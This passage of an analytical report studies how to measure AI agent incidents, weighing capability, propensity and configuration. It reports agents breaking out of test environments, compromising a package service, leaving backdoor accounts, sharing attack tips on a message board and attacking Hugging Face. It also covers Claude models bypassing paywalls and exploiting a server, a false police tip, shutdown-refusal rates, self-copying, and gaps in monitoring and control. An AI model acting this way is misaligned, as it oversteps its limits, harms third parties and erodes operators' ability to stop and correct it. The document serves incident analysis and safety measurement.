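They should also check which version was running. Two of the flaws that JFrog announced in July affect only versions before 7.133.6 and 7.133.11, respectively. JFrog's *Artifactory 7.133.3 Self-Managed* (2026) dates that version to January 22, so fixed versions had probably been available for months by then. If an agent used one of these flaws before the announcement, the operator would have had no public warning, but routine updating would still have prevented the break-in.

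### More searching finds more flaws

Even discoveries of genuine zero-days can become more common without any improvement in the models. JFrog's list of security advisories has 43 entries for Artifactory between July 27 and August 28, 2026, and only one from the nearly two years before that. The software can't have become so much worse in a month. People and models were presumably searching much harder after OpenAI's incident, and the list doesn't show how much of the increase came from better searchers rather than more searching.

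The same problem affects the incident itself. JFrog estimates that the full chain of events used 3 million GPU hours, equivalent to running one specialised AI chip continuously for more than 340 years. As an illustration, if each agent had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one of 100 independent agents would find it is about 10%. With 1,200 agents, roughly the number that Wijk and colleagues think used the message board, it is about 70%. The agents also shared what they learned, so their true odds may have been better.

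Extra searching helps a weak model much less, though. Wang and colleagues let two models work on each ExploitGym task for up to six hours. Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours. An operator therefore can't count on an old model to find more just because it runs for longer, and the ability to benefit from a long search is itself a sign of capability.

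A count of zero-days therefore needs a denominator, just as a count of incidents does. The most useful measure would be discoveries per GPU hour, or per dollar, on software that others have already searched thoroughly. If that rate rises with each generation, the models are getting better at finding flaws, whereas a rise in the total alone may just mean that somebody is paying for more attempts.

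### Easy break-ins can hide skilled agents

Agents have no reason to use a zero-day when a weak password is enough. The score for a break-in is therefore only a lower bound on the agent's ability, which may be much higher.

An easy break-in reveals little about how capable an agent is. In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 had both got into real companies without using a complex flaw. Mythos 5 is far better at writing exploits than Opus 4.7, which had only seven successes on ExploitGym. The incidents are good evidence that a complex flaw wasn't needed, but they don't show that Mythos 5 couldn't have used one.

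The bias also affects trends. If operators leave many passwords exposed, incidents could stay at level 1 for years even as models become capable of level 5. If operators then fix the passwords, the average level of the remaining incidents will rise even if no model has improved, because the easy break-ins are no longer counted. To separate these effects, investigators can rerun the agent in a sealed copy of the incident with the easy weakness removed. If the agent then finds a harder way in, it had skill that the original break-in didn't reveal.

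## Do agents try longer and more often when they are blocked?

Several of the 2026 break-ins started when an agent could not finish its task because its target was offline or the flaw it was supposed to use was no help, and it kept looking for another way. Developers call this persistence. If agents are becoming more persistent, their failed attempts should increase before serious incidents do, whichever weaknesses they eventually use. But people use the word for three different things, and we may learn little about the others from a trend in one.

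### Three meanings and their rates

| Meaning | Rate to measure |
|---|---|
| Continuing a blocked task by out-of-bounds means | Out-of-bounds attempts per blocked run, or per blocked hour |
| Keeping access to a system | Share of the systems an agent enters where it leaves a way back in |
| Resisting shutdown or copying itself | Share of genuine stop requests that an agent doesn't follow; copies per run beyond what its operators allowed |

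Anthropic uses "persistence" to mean continuing a task after being blocked, while security professionals usually use it to mean keeping access to a system. A reader who confused the two could think Claude had gained lasting access to government servers when it had only bypassed a paywall.

A run is blocked when the agent has no authorised way to finish, because the task is broken, a tool is missing or the task is beyond the model's skill. Continuing to try is often harmless, since an agent that tries forty authorised ways to compile a program is doing what its user wants. The count should therefore include only unauthorised attempts. Small variations on one trick should count as a single attempt, or one agent stuck in a loop could dominate the total.

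Reporting the share of runs with any attempt also helps. In AISI's July test, Mythos 5 averaged 0.4 out-of-bounds actions per run, but all of them occurred in nine of its 43 runs, which Anthropic later examined.

### Failed attempts come first

Any agent willing to misbehave can make an attempt, but it succeeds only if it also has the skill and a weakness to exploit. Attempts are therefore more common than successes, and they can begin while the defences still work.

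According to OpenAI's records, on May 8 an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files, which it couldn't open because it had no internet access. It tried to get online by compromising the package service, but failed. On May 12 an agent in a similar position left a note on the service asking others to upload the file it needed. By May 26 agents had reached the internet through the service. Agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's systems 64 days after the failed attempt.

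OpenAI pieced much of this together afterwards. One failed attempt among a huge number of training runs would hardly have justified stopping anything, but a rising rate of failed attempts might have if someone had been tracking it.

In August, Anthropic described a classifier that could count how often models aggressively probe or try to escape a test environment. It detects these attempts in real time, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Each run can therefore contribute only one flagged attempt, so attempts per run would fall after the classifier was introduced even if the models stayed the same. The share of runs with at least one attempt is the better figure for comparing the periods before and after its introduction.

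### Unsolved tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's ExploitGym runs are the best published evidence that being blocked matters. The 198 unsolved tasks were 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Dividing each share by the number of tasks behind it gives the ratio between the two rates:

*(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47*

So an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as one that some model had solved. If OpenAI counted each task once, the agents discussed at most 213 tasks, including at most about 15 of the 700 solved ones.

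The ratio probably overstates the effect of being blocked for an hour, because an agent that solves its task stops working, while one that hasn't solved it keeps going and has more time to come across the board. Being on the board also led agents into further misbehavior. Wijk and colleagues found that of 533 agents that had been on it for at least four hours when the attack on Hugging Face began, over 90% quickly joined the attack. To measure how often agents misbehave independently, investigators should count only what each agent did before it first read another agent's messages.

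Most blocked agents never used the board. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 used it. If there were 20,000 agents spread evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 would have had an unsolved task. Even if all the board's users came from that group, nearly three-quarters of the group would not have used it. With a larger launch, that share would be higher. Some of those agents may have had too little time to find the board, but an unsolvable task didn't make misbehaviour inevitable.

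### Broken, or merely too hard?

An unsolved task may be broken by a configuration fault, or it may be too hard for the models so far. Wijk and colleagues call a task impossible only if nobody could exploit the target through the assigned flaw. Some flaws can only crash a program, and the benchmark's developers could not always tell which.

The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible. According to the blog post *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, that estimate applies with the usual software protections off, and the share would probably be much higher with them on. But 30–40% of 898 tasks is 269 to 359, which is more than the 198 that OpenAI's models never solved. Either the estimate is too high, or models captured flags in at least about 70 tasks without using the assigned flaw. The second is quite possible, because models did this in the developers'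 own runs and OpenAI apparently never checked for it. The 198 tasks are therefore a poor list of the broken ones, since they may leave out some that are broken and include some that are just difficult.

A broken task will block every future model, so the attempts will continue until somebody removes the task. A hard task stops blocking models once they can solve it, so greater capability would then reduce misbehaviour. I would not count on that reduction, since people tend to give better models harder work.

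Evaluators could separate the effect of hard tasks from that of broken ones by taking hard tasks that an expert has solved in the intended way and deliberately breaking a copy of each. If agents go out of bounds about as often on the intact tasks as on the broken copies, fixing broken tasks will not be enough to prevent it. Evaluators could also reclassify a task from broken to hard whenever a later model solves it despite its supposed flaw.

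Being blocked explains only why an agent needed an alternative, and what it does next depends mostly on its propensities. Many of OpenAI's agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, and they could have stopped and reported this. The instructions made clear that only the assigned flaw would count, so *Brief notes* finds it hard to see the hacking as obedience.

### More reasoning, or a stronger inclination?

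Participation in the message board also rose with reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model can think before it finishes. OpenAI gave some agents far more reasoning than its products allow, to measure their maximum ability. It reports that the agents rarely gave up and often turned to more out-of-bounds methods as they went on.

Longer reasoning may make an agent more inclined to cheat, perhaps because it has exhausted the legitimate options. Or an agent with ten times as much reasoning may simply have ten times as many chances to try something. OpenAI's published comparison is per agent, so it doesn't separate these two explanations. The operator chooses the reasoning effort, so high effort is part of the setup. Capability may matter too, since a weaker model might have used the extra reasoning to repeat the same failed steps.

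The same problem affects any comparison of short runs with long ones. Suppose a blocked agent makes an out-of-bounds attempt on average twice in every 100 hours, and that this never changes. A hundred two-hour runs contain 200 hours and about 4 attempts, and a hundred 20-hour runs contain 2,000 hours and about 40. Attempts per run have risen tenfold without any change in the agents' behaviour. The correction is to divide by time:

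*hourly rate = out-of-bounds attempts ÷ total blocked hours*

Sometimes the only published figure is the share of runs with at least one attempt. If the attempts are independent and the runs are equally long, then:

*hourly rate = −ln(1 − share of runs with an attempt) ÷ hours per run*

In the example, the share rises from 3.9% to 33%, but both figures convert back to the same rate of 2 attempts per 100 hours. If a classifier ends each run at the first attempt, the right denominator for the rate is the hours worked up to that point.

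A model that works twice as fast will make twice as many attempts per hour, even if it behaves identically at each step. Reporting attempts per thousand actions as well would show whether speed explains the difference.

A harder problem is that the rate may not be constant during a run. Suppose agents make 1 attempt per 100 hours during the first ten hours and 3 per 100 during the next ten. Extending runs from ten hours to 20 would double the average hourly rate, even though agents would behave the same as before at any given hour. OpenAI's account of agents turning to worse methods over time suggests that this can happen. So does the fact that scope reminders wore off within a few turns in Anthropic's replays. Evaluators can avoid this mistake by comparing the same stretch of every run, such as the first ten hours, across generations of models. They should also use the same tasks, since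 the longest runs are mostly those with the hardest tasks.

Longer runs are a real source of risk, but a rise in attempts per run is weak evidence that models have become more persistent until someone divides the attempts by the hours the models spent blocked. The published incident reports don't give those hours. Distinguishing greater persistence from more time spent blocked will matter more as models become able to handle longer tasks.

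### Anthropic's October review

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, several of them in work unrelated to hacking. It groups them into four kinds: exploiting a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and using link shorteners to evade limits in Claude's web tool.

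In one case, Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a university's tool it needed for a scientific analysis, so it found a flaw in the university's server and ran commands there. In another, Mythos 5 was helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project and used a token from a state agency's public dashboard to query a database without paying. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports both incidents and that Anthropic's new tooling blocked all the described cases in the company's tests.

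Anthropic attributes most of the behaviours it disclosed to persistence, in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't complete a task as given. This doesn't show that Claude usually works around restrictions, because a review of unintended actions would leave out runs in which Claude met a paywall and stopped. To show how often Claude works around restrictions, Anthropic would need to report in how many runs Claude met one and in how many of those it stopped.

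Anthropic's simulated coding jobs come closer to giving a rate of escape attempts per blocked run. Escape attempts fell from one Claude release to the next, which is evidence against a general rise in persistence, at least for one company's models in simulation.

The case that attracted the most attention involved Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that its task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On July 18 it opened a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone near the scene. The tip went to spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police. Anthropic discovered it on September 28.

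Capability is a poor explanation for this incident, because even a modest model like Haiku can fill in a form. Haiku's operators had forbidden it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they had not forbidden it to submit forms. A rule against submitting forms, or the use of offline copies of the pages, would probably have prevented the tip, so by the counterfactual test this looks like a configuration problem.

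If anything, Haiku may not have been capable enough. A false lead in a murder case is arguably destructive, so a model with better judgement might have applied the existing rule to it. Anthropic thinks Haiku was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone.

The tip also doesn't show persistence, because nothing had blocked Haiku. It did the task it had been given, in a place where it should not have been allowed to. The tip therefore belongs in a count of incidents but not in a count of attempts at blocked tasks. This one easy case doesn't rule out capability as a cause of the others. Haiku might have been unable to find the flaw in the university's server, and rerunning that task with Haiku in a sealed copy would be an easy way to find out.

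### Keeping access

After OpenAI's agents took over the package service in June, one of them created an extra user account that would remain after its run ended. Over the following days, agents installed plugins that let them keep running commands on the service. OpenAI found the account and the plugins only after the service crashed in July.

Nobody had instructed the agents to do this. The agent that created the account gained little once its run was over, while later agents with similar tasks could benefit, so there is little reason to see this as self-preservation. AISI's agents also left behind accounts that others used.

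When an agent keeps access it has gained, the causes of later incidents are harder to separate. An earlier agent may have created an exposed account that looks like an operator's mistake. Someone investigating a later incident would then record a configuration fault, even though the earlier agent's skill and propensity to misbehave caused it.

This kind of persistence should be easier to detect than most, since an account or plugin remains in place after the run. Operators could check the accounts and plugins on each system against an approved list every day, which might have exposed the June account more than a week sooner. OpenAI describes individual cases but doesn't say how many systems its agents entered, so we can't yet calculate how often they leave something behind. That rate will also be noisy while agents enter few systems. Failed attempts to create accounts or install software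 would give an earlier signal.

### Refusing to stop

The newest results on shutdown, from October, are in *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026). The study cut off recordings of working agents at ten different positions, inserted one of six messages, such as a direct order to stop or a notice that the task was cancelled, and asked each of seven models to respond. The model could stop, postpone, refuse or check a digital signature to confirm that the message came from its operator. The study ran 63,000 tests.

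The models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests based on fixing software bugs, 3.6% of those based on command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2) and 1.4% of those based on real developers' sessions. Nobody told the models to resist, but even postponing the shutdown or issuing one more command counted as a failure. The tests did not give the models a shutdown mechanism to sabotage, so the results are little evidence of how far a model would go to avoid being switched off.

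The researchers also ran the command-line and bug-fixing tests without the signature check. In a separate test, they hid fake stop requests in files and query results that agents read during command-line tasks. The correct response was to ignore these requests and keep working.

| Model (command-line tasks) | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no signature check | Wrongly stopped for a hidden fake request |
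|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Configuration had a large effect. Across the two benchmarks, the models failed to stop about 12% of the time when they could not check a stop request's signature and about 2% when they could. The signature may not explain the whole difference, because the version with the check also told the models who the trusted operator was and how to stop. Fable 5's results suggest that much of what looks like resistance can be reasonable suspicion. It ignored nearly a quarter of the unsigned requests, but it fell for only one of the fake ones, and in the command-line tests it always stopped when it could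 check the signature.

Suspicion can't explain all the failures, since 61% of those in the developers' sessions came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Models gave other reasons, including that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. Kimi K3 took a warning about its budget as a reason to hurry and apply its fix. These stated reasons may not be the real ones, and models gave no reason for about half of the failures in the bug-fixing tests. Still, the stated reasons seem to fit a tendency to finish the task better than a wish to survive.

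The models also did not become steadily harder to stop as the work went on. In the bug-fixing tests, failures rose from 0.3% near the start to 1.2% near the end. In the command-line tests, they peaked at 4.5% around the middle and then fell to 1.9%. Qwen's rate fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, largely because it questioned fewer of the later requests.

Greater capability doesn't appear to cause these results either. With the check available, Qwen, a fairly small model, had the highest average rate, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 were close to zero. This is only weak evidence that capability lowers the rate, because the models come from different companies and were trained differently.

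Earlier evidence is mixed. Schlatter and colleagues ran the experiment in which models disabled a shutdown script while solving mathematics problems. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on halting AI agents, cites their finding that most models became more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, where an operator would naturally put it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) replies that most of the results from twelve of the models could well be evidence against widespread resistance.

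*The Law of Stop* also points out that a model's refusal to shut down has no effect unless the program running the model carries it out. An operator who can end that program from outside doesn't need the model to agree. A refusal is therefore a useful early sign of a propensity to resist shutdown, but it leads to a loss of control only if the configuration gives the model some power over its own shutdown.

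### Copying under instruction

Tests of self-replication require even closer attention to what the agent was told to do. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes tests in which agents must keep an AI service running as demand changes. In the newer scenario, an automated process periodically shrinks the service to reclaim resources, and the agent can no longer rely on expanding the service where it is.

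The operator in these tests asks for a service that stays available, and running more copies is an ordinary way to provide one, so an agent that copies itself may just be doing its job. Copying should count as misbehavior only when the agent exceeds its quota or ignores an order not to spread.

An agent that copies itself more when threatened with termination may still be trying to get its task done, because the threat is also an obstacle to the task. A better test would announce the shutdown only after the agent has finished. Copies made then would not help with the task, so even a few would be more worrying than many made to keep a service online.

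## How much warning do the indicators give, and how should they be combined?

OpenAI's agents had been going out of bounds for weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. The table lists the main warnings in OpenAI's technical report and the number of days from each one to July 11, when an agent first ran its own commands on Hugging Face's systems.

| Date | Event | Days before the breach | Did anybody at OpenAI notice at the time? |
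|---|---|---|---|
| April 20 | First known case of an agent writing a stray file to the package service | 82 | Not as far as OpenAI reports |
| May 8 | An agent tries to reach the internet through the service and fails | 64 | Not as far as OpenAI reports |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through the service | 46 | An internal team saw some of the activity around then |
| June 26 | Agents gain administrator access to the service | 15 | Not until July 5 |
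| June 27 | A monitoring tool flags suspicious scanning | 14 | Yes, but the run continued |
| July 5 | Responders look into a crash and find the administrator access | 6 | Yes, and they rebuilt the service |
| July 8 | Agents get back onto the internet | 3 | Not as far as OpenAI reports |

People can act on a warning only after they notice it. The failed attempt on May 8 came nine weeks before the breach, but OpenAI had 14 days from the alert on June 27. It would have had about 46 days if the team that saw the activity in late May had understood it. OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the attack until July 20, nine days after the breach.

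### Why the warnings didn't stop the attack

The early warnings looked minor, since several of the agents in May were just looking for a missing file.

The responders on June 27 knew about the agents' message board, but the leaders of incident response did not see its significance. They might have seen it with automated monitoring of the agents' written reasoning, but OpenAI had mostly used that monitoring on internal coding work rather than on research runs.

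The most important reason is probably that no rule required anyone to stop the run. The on-call staff had to decide on the spot how serious a very unusual event was. OpenAI now acknowledges that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because staff had an alert two weeks before the breach and let the run continue. OpenAI's new default of pausing the activity if staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm seems more useful. It would probably have stopped the run on June 27, since the responders confirmed that the scanning was real.

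The agents worked fast enough for even these delays to matter. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, or about 290 an hour. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes and allows them another 30 to rule out a false alarm. At the same pace, agents could take about 290 more actions before anyone paused them.

This sequence doesn't show that a failed escape attempt reliably gives nine weeks' warning. We know about it because it ended in a breach and investigators then searched backwards for its beginnings. Other training runs may have contained similar attempts that led to nothing. Estimating how well such signals predict serious incidents would require OpenAI to publish how often each kind of signal occurred and how often a serious incident followed.

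### What process safety can teach

Refineries and chemical plants have the same difficulty, because their worst accidents are too rare to learn from by counting. The Energy Institute's *Performance indicators* (2011) defines leading indicators as signs, before a problem occurs, of how adequate an organisation's risk controls are, and lagging indicators as evidence of how the controls performed once a problem occurred. *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), from Britain's safety regulator, HSE, recommends developing both for major hazards.

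The same event can be a leading or a lagging indicator, depending on which accident people are trying to prevent. The takeover of OpenAI's package service on June 26 was a lagging indicator for the security of that service, but a leading indicator for the attack on Hugging Face.

Some of the most useful leading indicators for agents, as the Energy Institute defines the term, measure configuration rather than the agents' behaviour. An operator could track the share of test environments that somebody checked for open connections before the run, the number of tasks with no known solution, and the time it takes to stop every agent after an order to stop. The operator can start measuring all of these before any agent has misbehaved.

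Process safety specialists also learned not to treat minor accidents as a measure of the risk of major ones. A plant can have few slips and falls while its equipment is close to exploding. *Thinking about process safety* (Hopkins, 2009) recounts that the Baker panel, which investigated BP, warned companies against assuming that indicators of personal safety also measure process safety. The panel also criticised BP for relying on lagging indicators, and Hopkins thinks its report sometimes confused the two issues.

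The lesson applies fairly well to agents. A false tip to the police or an evaded paywall is more like a slip than an explosion. If a developer adds a rule against submitting forms, its total number of incidents may fall sharply while the chance that its agents break into another company stays the same. Developers should therefore publish separate trends for minor and severe incidents.

A leading indicator can show that a control is weak, which is often enough reason to repair it, but even a good one doesn't forecast when an accident will happen. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, cautions that leading metrics are "not predictive of the future".

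### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how fast agents are improving. It is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine learning and security tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form:

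*chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ)*

Here *t* is the time a human needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon (the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success), and *k* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours for the best public models of early 2026. These figures imply that *k* is about two-thirds, and the same curve gives a 20% chance of success on a task that takes a human 96 hours. An operator running hundreds of agents should therefore not treat the 50% horizon as the limit of what the agents can do. However, repeated attempts help less than they would if they were independent, because a model tends to succeed every time on some tasks and never on others of the same length.

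METR's time horizon measures tasks by how long they take humans. People often mistake it for the length of time an agent can work alone, but METR notes that agents are usually several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. The 10 to 34 hours of activity in Anthropic's incidents are therefore not comparable with a horizon of 12 hours.

METR's original tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and newer models have passed that point. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Faisal's (2026) summary of their main results in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a work week. The length of task that models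 can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold a year. Most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates.

The growth rate of the time horizon is more reliable than its level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is about 4.3 months of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months. Anyone who planned to tighten security when models reached a 40-hour horizon could therefore act more than four months early or late, which is longer than the whole sequence of warnings at OpenAI.

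Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always increase difficulty by the same amount, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. It was therefore much easier for models to progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

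Time horizons also appear to be far shorter on ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from METR's chart. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Ordinary work is messier than a benchmark and often has no automatic check. Breaking into a computer is closer to a benchmark in that second respect, because an agent can usually tell whether it got in, so the shorter horizons on ordinary work give little reassurance about security.

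A more basic limit of the time horizon as a predictor of misbehaviour is that it measures only capability. In Anthropic's simulations, for instance, the more capable Claude Mythos 5.1 did severe harm less often than Mythos 5. METR also excludes work that many people could easily share, such as searching a large amount of text for one item. Searching the internet for exposed passwords is this kind of work, and the hundreds of agents in the Hugging Face attack could divide it among themselves.

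METR checks for cheating to correct its capability scores, but its reviews could still provide a measure of propensity. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes to be illegitimate. If METR published this rate for each model and task length, readers could see whether cheating rises as tasks get longer and whether newer models cheat less.

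### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

A developer may test a model on a few thousand requests and then release it to people who send billions, so a behaviour that never appears in the test can easily appear after release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate how likely this is.

For each test request, the researchers first estimate the probability that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. A request that produced a harmless answer once may still produce a harmful answer once in every 100,000 tries. They either run the same request many times or read the probability of a particular answer directly from the model. They then extrapolate from the ten riskiest requests in the test to estimate the probability for the riskiest request in a much larger set.

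The extrapolation relies on a pattern from extreme value statistics. Each time the number of requests grows tenfold, the logarithm of the highest probability moves closer to zero, shrinking in magnitude by a roughly constant factor. In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 requests triggers the behaviour once in a million tries, and the riskiest of 1,000 triggers it once in 10,000. The logarithm goes from −6 to −4, so its magnitude shrinks by about a third with each tenfold increase.

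| Requests | Logarithm (base 10) of the highest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | −6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (tested) | −4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | −1.19 | 6.5% |

The model is the same in every row. The highest probability rises only because a larger set of requests is more likely to include an unusually risky one.

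More requests also mean more chances for each small risk to materialise. If requests 1 to *n* have probabilities *p₁* to *pₙ*, then:

*chance of at least one incident = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)*

Suppose every request has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an incident. A test of 1,000 requests then has a 0.1% chance of producing at least one, while a million requests have a 63% chance. Incidents can therefore go from none in testing to several after release even if capability, propensity and configuration stay the same. The forecast is a useful baseline because it estimates how many incidents to expect if only exposure has grown. More incidents than that are a reason to look for another cause.

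The forecasts were fairly accurate in the researchers' own experiments. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk of misuse among 90,000, they were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. They also tested whether different system prompts would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose answers that involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or moving its own data elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

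Those tests used multiple-choice questions, and a model may answer such questions differently from how it acts during a long task. The method also assumes that later requests come from the same mix as the test requests, which will often be false because people give agents new kinds of work as the agents improve. The largest forecasts covered a thousandfold increase, whereas Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts was nearly half a million times larger than a test of 1,000.

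OpenAI's July incident would also have violated the assumption that runs are independent, because the agents shared what they found. The formula above multiplies the chances as if each agent worked alone, so it would have badly underestimated the size of the attack. Developers who let agents share a service could instead test whole groups of agents and forecast the risk per group.

### How well have forecasters done?

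Recent forecasts of AI progress have tended to be too low, including one for hacking skill. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median forecasts with the results. The forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer-use tasks, the forecast was 60%. Epoch AI called this fairly close when it put the best score at 66.3%, but later revised that score to 72.6%. The forecast for Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag hacking exercises, was 20 percentage points too low.

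The forecasts for 2026 became outdated even faster. In January, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of exceeding 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at around 12 hours, more than twice that of the model released two and a half months earlier. Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her prediction already looked much too conservative, although METR's estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If METR's November figure of about a work week is comparable, the outcome is near the top of her range.

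The errors may get worse if AI speeds up its own development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, cite METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as before. They call AI's contribution to this speedup very unexpected, although they were already among the forecasters who expected the fastest progress. If models improve twice as fast, six months' warning of a dangerous capability might shrink to three.

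These forecasts are about capability, but forecasts of agent incidents have a much shorter record. Daily AI Bites' *METR Study* reports that, before the attack on Hugging Face, METR expected unauthorised deployments of agents to become substantially more robust within months. The forecast was right in direction, but nobody can score it precisely because it gave no number and didn't define "substantially". Cotra, who had forecast AI progress for years and helped to investigate the attack, titled her essay about it *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

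The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) makes a more testable forecast, that an AI-led cyberattack will steal a closed model's complete weights (the numbers that make up the model). Of the 69 predictions it has graded since 2018, State of AI Report counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. That is a respectable record for specific predictions, but they cover topics ranging from regulation to company finances, so the record is weak evidence about this one.

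Forecasters have tended to underestimate capability, so it would be unwise to delay a security measure until the date they expect models to need it. Operators can instead tie the measure to a test result, and set the required result low enough to leave time to put the measure in place.

### Combining the indicators

No single indicator can separate the causes reliably, but several together might. One way to combine them is with likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a reading is under one explanation than under another. By Bayes' rule:

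*new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio*

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether capability or configuration is the main reason that break-ins have become more common. The analyst starts with even odds, or 1 to 1, and has three readings with invented likelihood ratios:

- Agents succeed more often against hardened targets, which is 4 times as likely if capability is the main reason.
- More of the break-ins need a zero-day, which is 3 times as likely.
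- Incidents per run have risen, which is 1.5 times as likely.

If the readings are independent, the odds become 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18 to 1 in favour of capability, or about 95%.

But the results on hardened targets and the use of zero-days may reflect the same evidence. Both depend on how well agents find and exploit flaws, and an analyst might have taken both from the same break-in. In that case only the ratios of 4 and 1.5 should count, which gives odds of 6 to 1, or a probability of about 86%. The remaining doubt rises from 5% to 14%.

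Most pairs of indicators will partly overlap. The analyst should then ask how much more likely the zero-days are under the capability explanation, given that agents are already known to do better against hardened targets. If they are 1.5 times as likely, rather than 3 times, the odds are 9 to 1 in favor of the capability explanation, or a 90% probability.

Leaving out an explanation is a larger error. The three readings might be just as likely if the main reason were propensity rather than capability, for example because newer models are more willing to use skills that older ones already had. With equal starting odds for all three explanations, the weights become 18 for capability, 18 for propensity and 1 for configuration. The probability of capability falls from 95% to about 49% on the same evidence. The readings nearly rule out configuration, but they don't distinguish capability from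 propensity. For that, the analyst would need another indicator, such as a comparison between equally capable models with different training.

The case in which capability and configuration were both necessary for the misbehavior also needs its own entry. Without one, the calculation will assign a joint cause to one category or the other with far too much confidence.

These ratios are invented because nobody has measured the real ones. Developers could measure them by making changes with known causes, for example in 20 sealed trials that change only the model's capability and 20 that change only the configuration. If an indicator rises in 16 of the first 20 and in 4 of the others, its likelihood ratio is about 4. These trials would also show which indicators tend to rise together. Until somebody has run them, reporting a range of plausible ratios is more honest than reporting a single percentage.

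### Fixing thresholds in advance

Likelihood ratios are useful for explaining a trend, but an operator who gets an alert at night needs a simpler rule. The rule can be worth having even if most of its alerts are false alarms.

Suppose that 1% of weeks are followed by a serious breach within the next week, and that an alarm goes off in 90% of those weeks and 10% of the others. The alarm's likelihood ratio is 9, so an alarm raises the odds of a breach from 1:99 to 1:11, a chance of about 8%. If a breach would do 100 times as much harm as pausing the agents, and a pause would prevent it, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a breach exceeds 1%. The right policy is therefore to pause after every alarm, even though 11 of every 12 alarms will be false.

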